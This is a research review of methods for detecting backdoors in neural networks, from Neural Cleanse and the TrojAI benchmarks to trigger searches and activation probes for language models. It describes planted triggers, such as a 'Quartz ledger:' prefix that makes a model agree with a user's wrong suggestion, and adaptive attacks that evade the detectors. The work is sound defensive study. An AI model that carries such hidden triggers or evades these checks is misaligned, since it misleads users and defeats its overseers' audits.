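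The other failure appeared in large networks. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* covers four designs with 19 to 152 layers, trained separately on CIFAR10 and on traffic signs. Each of the eight combinations had one clean network and one with a backdoor, whose trigger was a white square or triangle covering 3.5% of the image. Neural Cleanse judged both networks correctly in only one combination, the 19-layer design on CIFAR10. It flagged both networks as infected in two combinations and passed both as clean in the other five. In the deeper networks, the recovered triggers looked more like objects of the target class than like the real trigger. One pair of networks per combination is too few for a reliable error rate. The paper still rates Neural Cleanse as the most robust of the three detectors tested, ahead of ABS and MNTD.

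Lukas and Kerschbaum found similar problems with a trigger well within the method's range, a 3×3-pixel picture of an apple. On CIFAR10, poisoning twenty images was enough for the attack to succeed 99% of the time. With twenty poisoned images, their own detector scored 0.80, and Neural Cleanse did worse than their detector at every number of poisoned images they tried. They blame local minima, solutions that no small adjustment can improve though a better one exists elsewhere. The search often stopped at a generic pattern that had little in common with the apple.

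One of these patterns looked like an airplane and made the network label images "airplane". No attacker had planted it. The search produced it because the network had learned what airplanes look like. Researchers call a trigger-like weakness that arises from ordinary training a natural trojan. If uninfected labels have small triggers of this kind, the attacker's target label no longer stands out.

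The two studies disagree about large networks. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that Neural Cleanse could detect backdoors in larger models but often recovered the wrong trigger. In smaller models it often missed the backdoor, but when it detected one, it recovered the trigger accurately. Their evidence on larger models comes partly from ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, whereas the deep networks in the 2022 evaluation had 10 or 43. Having more labels to compare may have helped Neural Cleanse detect the backdoors.

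Repair also works poorly when the recovered trigger is wrong. Lukas and Kerschbaum tested each repair method with 1% of the training data and limited the loss of accuracy to two percentage points. Retraining with the recovered trigger lowered the patch attack's success rate from 100% to 13% on CIFAR10, but only from 97% to 83% on ImageNet. Retraining on clean images with a penalty on large weights, which requires no trigger, lowered it to 13% on CIFAR10 and 23% on ImageNet. The recovered trigger had been far more useful against the BadNets backdoors in the 2019 tests.

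Some of these failures may be due to how the testers ran the method. Wang and colleagues warn users of their code that, in several cases they know of, incorrect settings led to poor detection and removal. The settings include the learning rate, the number of rounds and the initial penalty on the size of the mask. The 2022 evaluation and the tests by Ma and colleagues both used the published code, which makes programming mistakes less likely but does not rule out unsuitable settings. Lukas and Kerschbaum wrote their own version and searched systematically for good settings. The problem with two labels follows from the formula, so no settings can fix it.

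### Backdoors that no detector can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. The proof has two versions, which differ in what the detector can access.

In the black-box version, the detector can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The attacker can add the backdoor to any model, using a digital signature scheme. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but that, by assumption, only the holder of a secret key can produce. Only an input with a valid signature activates the backdoor, so finding a trigger without the key would require forging a signature. But a Neural Cleanse user has the network's weights, and this version doesn't protect the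 attacker against someone who inspects them.

The white-box version of Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. But they proved this only for particular algorithms that learn from random features. In these algorithms, the network first transforms the input with randomly chosen numbers, and training determines only how to combine the results. The attacker tampers with the random numbers and leaves the training data alone. Lukas and Kerschbaum noted in 2023 that nobody knew whether undetectable backdoors would survive attempts at repair.

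The theorem shows that an attacker can build certain undetectable backdoors, not that every backdoor is undetectable. Neural Cleanse found the BadNets squares in the original paper's tests. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that attackers who only poison labels cannot get the same kind of protection. Their backdoor works only if the training procedure learns from labelled examples which inputs contain a trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

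Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret behind the trigger was simple, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples. When working out the secret was as hard as a known cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. The argument is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of inputs with the trigger, which a Neural Cleanse user doesn't have.

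## Did trigger inversion hold up in independent tests and on language models?

Later researchers kept the general idea of trigger inversion but replaced the 2019 detector with methods that differ in what data they require, where they search for a trigger or how they evaluate the results. The largest independent tests mostly covered these newer methods.

### Three successors

DeepInspect, from 2019, works without the clean images that Neural Cleanse needs. It trains a second network to generate candidate triggers, then looks for a label whose trigger is unusually small, as Neural Cleanse does. *TROJANZOO*, a benchmark that Pang, Zhang and colleagues released in December 2020, measured an average running time of about 410 seconds per network for DeepInspect and 1,800 for Neural Cleanse.

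ABS, also from 2019, stimulates neurons to find suspicious ones, then searches for an input pattern that activates them while disturbing the other neurons as little as possible. In the same benchmark, it took about as long as Neural Cleanse (1,900 seconds).

FeatureRE (2022) addresses triggers that are not fixed patches, such as WaNet's warps. The network can respond to these triggers only if they produce something similar inside it each time, so FeatureRE searches for a common pattern in the internal activations. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US research programme TrojAI, gives FeatureRE's detection accuracy as 93% on attacks that included WaNet, better than earlier defences. That figure comes from FeatureRE's developers, and an adaptive attack later evaded the method.

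Another method, K-Arm, reduces the number of searches. It works on one label at a time and keeps returning to those whose triggers are small or shrinking fast. According to its developers, this cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS.

### What TrojanZoo found

Most of these comparisons came from researchers testing their own methods, each with different triggers, images and networks. Pang and colleagues built TrojanZoo to run attacks and defences under the same conditions. They tested 8 of its 12 attacks and 12 of its 15 defences, using five image datasets and three network designs. For each attack and setting, they trained ten infected networks.

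In tests, a single-pixel trigger was enough for many attacks to succeed more than 95% of the time. On CIFAR10, enlarging the trigger from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels raised the success rate of most attacks by less than 10%. An attacker therefore gains little from a larger trigger, except a better chance of evading a detector that looks for small ones.

Neural Cleanse and similar detectors often recovered triggers that only partly overlapped with the attacker's. Pang and colleagues also found that unlearning, the most effective remedy in the 2019 tests, could fix the existing backdoor but introduce new vulnerabilities.

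Most defences failed against adaptive attacks. Combining different kinds of defence worked much better, such as inspecting the network before use and then filtering its inputs. One reason may be that the two make conflicting demands on the attacker, since the attacks with the highest success rates were also the easiest for input filters to catch.

### TrojAI's tests on hidden networks

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. The test teams produced 19,264 models, ranging from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters, and about half of the models had backdoors.

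In each round, research teams received example models and submitted a detector as a sealed software package. NIST ran it on models the teams had never seen, on machines without internet access, so nobody could adjust the detector or look for the backdoor by hand. Because teams could submit repeatedly and might learn about the test set from their results, most rounds also had a third set of models in reserve.

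The teams had an advantage over Neural Cleanse users because they knew which of the example models were infected. TopoTrigger, for instance, reconstructs several compact triggers and passes their shape, colour and effect to a classifier trained on known clean and infected networks. Its accuracy rose by about 10% with every tenfold increase in the number of training networks.

Reese and colleagues list results for trigger inversion in 17 rounds. The main measure, AUC, is the probability that a detector gives a random infected model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so random guessing scores 0.5. A second measure, cross entropy, penalises confident mistakes, and a detector that always answers "50%" scores 0.69. The table shows the best result in each round.

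| Type of model | Rounds | Highest AUC | Lowest cross entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.30–0.48 |
| Smaller language models for specific tasks | 5 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.26–0.33 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.17–0.28 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 2 | 1.00 | 0.06–0.11 |
| Cybersecurity models | 2 | 0.71–0.99 | 0.29–0.65 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

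These figures somewhat overstate how well trigger inversion worked. The list omits some TrojAI rounds, and results varied widely between teams, with AUCs from 0.61 to 0.93 in one image round. The detector described for reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, measures how sensitive the agent's decisions are to small changes in what it observes, and does not reconstruct triggers.

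Even so, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew. The main alternative, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. It is much faster but was much less effective on large models than on small ones.

Trigger inversion took a lot of computing time on object detectors. These models find and label several things in one picture, which multiplies the possible combinations of object, position and target. In one round, backdoor detection methods had ten minutes per model, but Neural Cleanse, ABS and similar methods needed 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, which was developed for object detectors, finished in a few hundred seconds by first selecting the most suspicious pairs of classes and then focusing on the most promising positions.

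Detectors also transferred poorly between rounds. NIST tested the detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. One team's entry did well in its own round but badly in both others, although another team's detectors transferred better as the programme went on. Detectors built for images needed substantial redesign to work on text.

As in TrojanZoo, combining methods helped. For one image round, the testers combined 17 detectors from three teams and reached a cross entropy of 0.148, about 0.08 lower than the best combination from a single team.

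According to Reese and colleagues, no method yet removes a backdoor completely without damaging the model. In a test on image classifiers, attacks still succeeded 24% of the time after pruning, and pruning reduced the accuracy of clean networks to 51%. A method that corrects suspicious activations lowered the success rate to 7% with almost no loss of accuracy, but its developers had trained it on 144 networks with known backdoors.

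### False alarms from natural trojans

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. To study them, the testers looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had classified as infected. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models.

The cause is unclear. In several rounds, the misjudged models had received more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist adversarial examples by training on them. But the paper on a method called Ex-Ray found that natural trojans were common where there was no adversarial training.

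Ex-Ray checks whether a reconstructed trigger only reflects the ordinary differences between two classes, as with the airplane-like pattern that Lukas and Kerschbaum found. If so, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. Adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

The testers also tried to create natural trojans by optimising patches to cause consistent mistakes in clean and infected traffic-sign networks, most of which had some protection against adversarial examples. Large patches usually worked on both kinds of network. Small patches, covering 5% to 15% of the sign, succeeded more than 80% of the time only when they effectively reproduced a planted trigger. The planted triggers themselves worked almost every time. This supports the 2019 assumption that a planted trigger is unusually small for its effect, at least in networks trained this way.

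### Why language models are harder

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor in a language model. The model normally answers questions about capital cities correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer, but when the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with whatever the user suggested.

Searching for such a phrase is harder than searching for a patch. A computer can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether that helps, but it can't adjust text gradually. Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between "quartz" and "granite". With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than three quadrillion possible three-token triggers.

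PICCOLO and DBS, two methods from TrojAI, get around the first difficulty by treating an unknown word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. Gradient descent can adjust the weights gradually, and DBS then pushes the mixture towards a single token. PICCOLO reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models, but these models performed specific tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive.

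Neural Cleanse also requires a list of labels to search through, which a model that writes free text doesn't have. The "Quartz ledger" example doesn't even have a fixed malicious answer, because the answer depends on the user's suggestion.

### CSO-LLM and tasks with a few possible answers

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this last problem by studying language models that answer with one token from a fixed list, but it still faces a textual version of natural trojans. Adding "magnificent" to a bad film review may make a model call it positive, even though nobody planted a backdoor. Trigger length cannot distinguish the two cases, since a natural trigger can be just as short as a planted one.

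Their method therefore scores a candidate trigger $z$ for a target answer $t$ with two terms:

$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda C_t(z)$$

The program calculates $M_t(z)$ by adding $z$ to clean prompts whose correct answer is not $t$. For each prompt, it subtracts the probability of $t$ from the probability of the correct answer, then averages the results. A value near −1 means $z$ makes the model answer $t$ almost every time.

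The second term, $C_t(z)$, measures how closely the change that $z$ causes in the model's activations matches the difference between ordinary prompts of the two classes. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review shifts the activations much as making the review positive would, so the word receives a penalty, but a planted phrase can produce the target class by shifting them in a different direction. The weight of the penalty is $\lambda$, and a low total is suspicious.

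In one infected model, the trigger word "seriously" ranked 830th among single tokens when scored by the first term alone. Adding the penalty moved it up to second and dropped "Effective" from first to 2,354th.

The full search starts with the 20 best tokens for each answer and adds one token at a time until the score stops improving much. It then compares the answers using the first term. If there are only two answers, it applies a fixed threshold instead, which avoids Neural Cleanse's failure on networks with two labels.

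Li and colleagues tested Flan-T5-small, Flan-T5-large, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, the last with about 4 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and sorted questions into seven topics. The triggers were the rare token "mb" and the inconspicuous phrase "Tell me seriously". Each setting had ten infected models, and each combination of model and task had ten clean ones for comparison.

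The following totals combine all eight pairs of model and task at the higher of the poisoning rates tested.

| | "mb" | "Tell me seriously" |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors detected with the correct target | 156 of 160 | 149 of 160 |
| Trigger tokens recovered | 158 of 160 | 451 of 480 |

The search wrongly flagged 5 of 80 clean models. Without the penalty, it flagged 76 of them and identified almost none of the backdoors correctly. PICCOLO did fairly well on the reviews but missed most of the backdoors in the question task. The recovery totals may contain a copying error, because the figures for Qwen3-4B are identical on both tasks for CSO-LLM and two other methods.

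The full search took about 23 hours on one graphics processor for Qwen3-0.6B, even with only two possible answers. A faster version, which optimises the numerical representations of tokens instead of choosing real words, took 20 minutes. It detected slightly fewer backdoors and cannot identify the trigger.

An adaptive attack also defeated both versions. The full search found all ten backdoors when the trigger was "magnificent" but none when it was "fabulous magnificent". The attack was easier to notice, since other positive words often activated the backdoor too, and an existing filter for out-of-place words removed the trigger.

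Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about language models, writing that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". CSO-LLM contradicts the literal claim, since an updated form of trigger inversion found short, fixed triggers in language models. But Reese and colleagues are concerned with very large models and with triggers such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Li and colleagues tested neither, and they describe detection in models that write freely as a much more ambitious goal for future work. Their running times also suggest that computing time would be a serious problem for such models.

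### Searching for the response or the memorised trigger

BAIT, which won TrojAI's large-language-model rounds, searches for the malicious response instead of the trigger. When a model is trained to produce a fixed sentence in response to a trigger, it learns a strong association between the words of that sentence. Given the first word after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word and looks for continuations that the model gives unusually high probability across many prompts.

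Across 125 models, including three accessible only through OpenAI's service, its developers reported an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that searched for triggers. In the TrojAI round in the table above, it scored a perfect 1.00, but the test set contained only 12 models. The other perfect score came from a method that looks for unusually well-memorised text, so neither team had to reconstruct the trigger first.

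TrojAI's testers later took the four detectors that had earned perfect scores and ran them on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied greatly, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. BAIT's approach also assumes a fixed response, which the "Quartz ledger" backdoor does not have.

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack, published by Bullwinkel and colleagues in 2026, relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training examples. It has the suspect model generate text, collects recurring phrases, and tests which of them change the model's outputs and internal attention in suspicious ways. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate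 could still be as high as about 20%. The method also recovered working triggers from most of six models backdoored to write insecure code.

The method depends on the trigger appearing in the generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered one model and one part of the method, but it shows why a topic or tone is harder to recover than a fixed phrase.

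However, a search may not need to find the exact phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also made infected models give harmful answers. The researchers chose these words themselves, so the result does not show how easily an automatic search would find them.

### Detecting backdoors from internal activations

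The main alternative is to monitor a model's activations while it processes a prompt. A linear probe measures how far the activations lie along one direction. TrojAI researchers found such directions by comparing prompts that activated a backdoor with prompts that did not. The probes' average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to produce the malicious response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later in the text.

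These researchers already knew the triggers, which a defender normally does not. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also cites probes that reached an AUC above 0.99 without knowing the trigger, using general pairs of contrasting prompts. However, those results came from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue. Such a probe can flag a backdoor when it becomes active, whereas trigger inversion aims to find the backdoor before anyone uses the model.

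Activations can also be a misleading guide to backdoors. TrojAI researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, on an infected language model but could not isolate a feature for its backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it. Removing the features that best detect a trigger therefore may not disable the backdoor.
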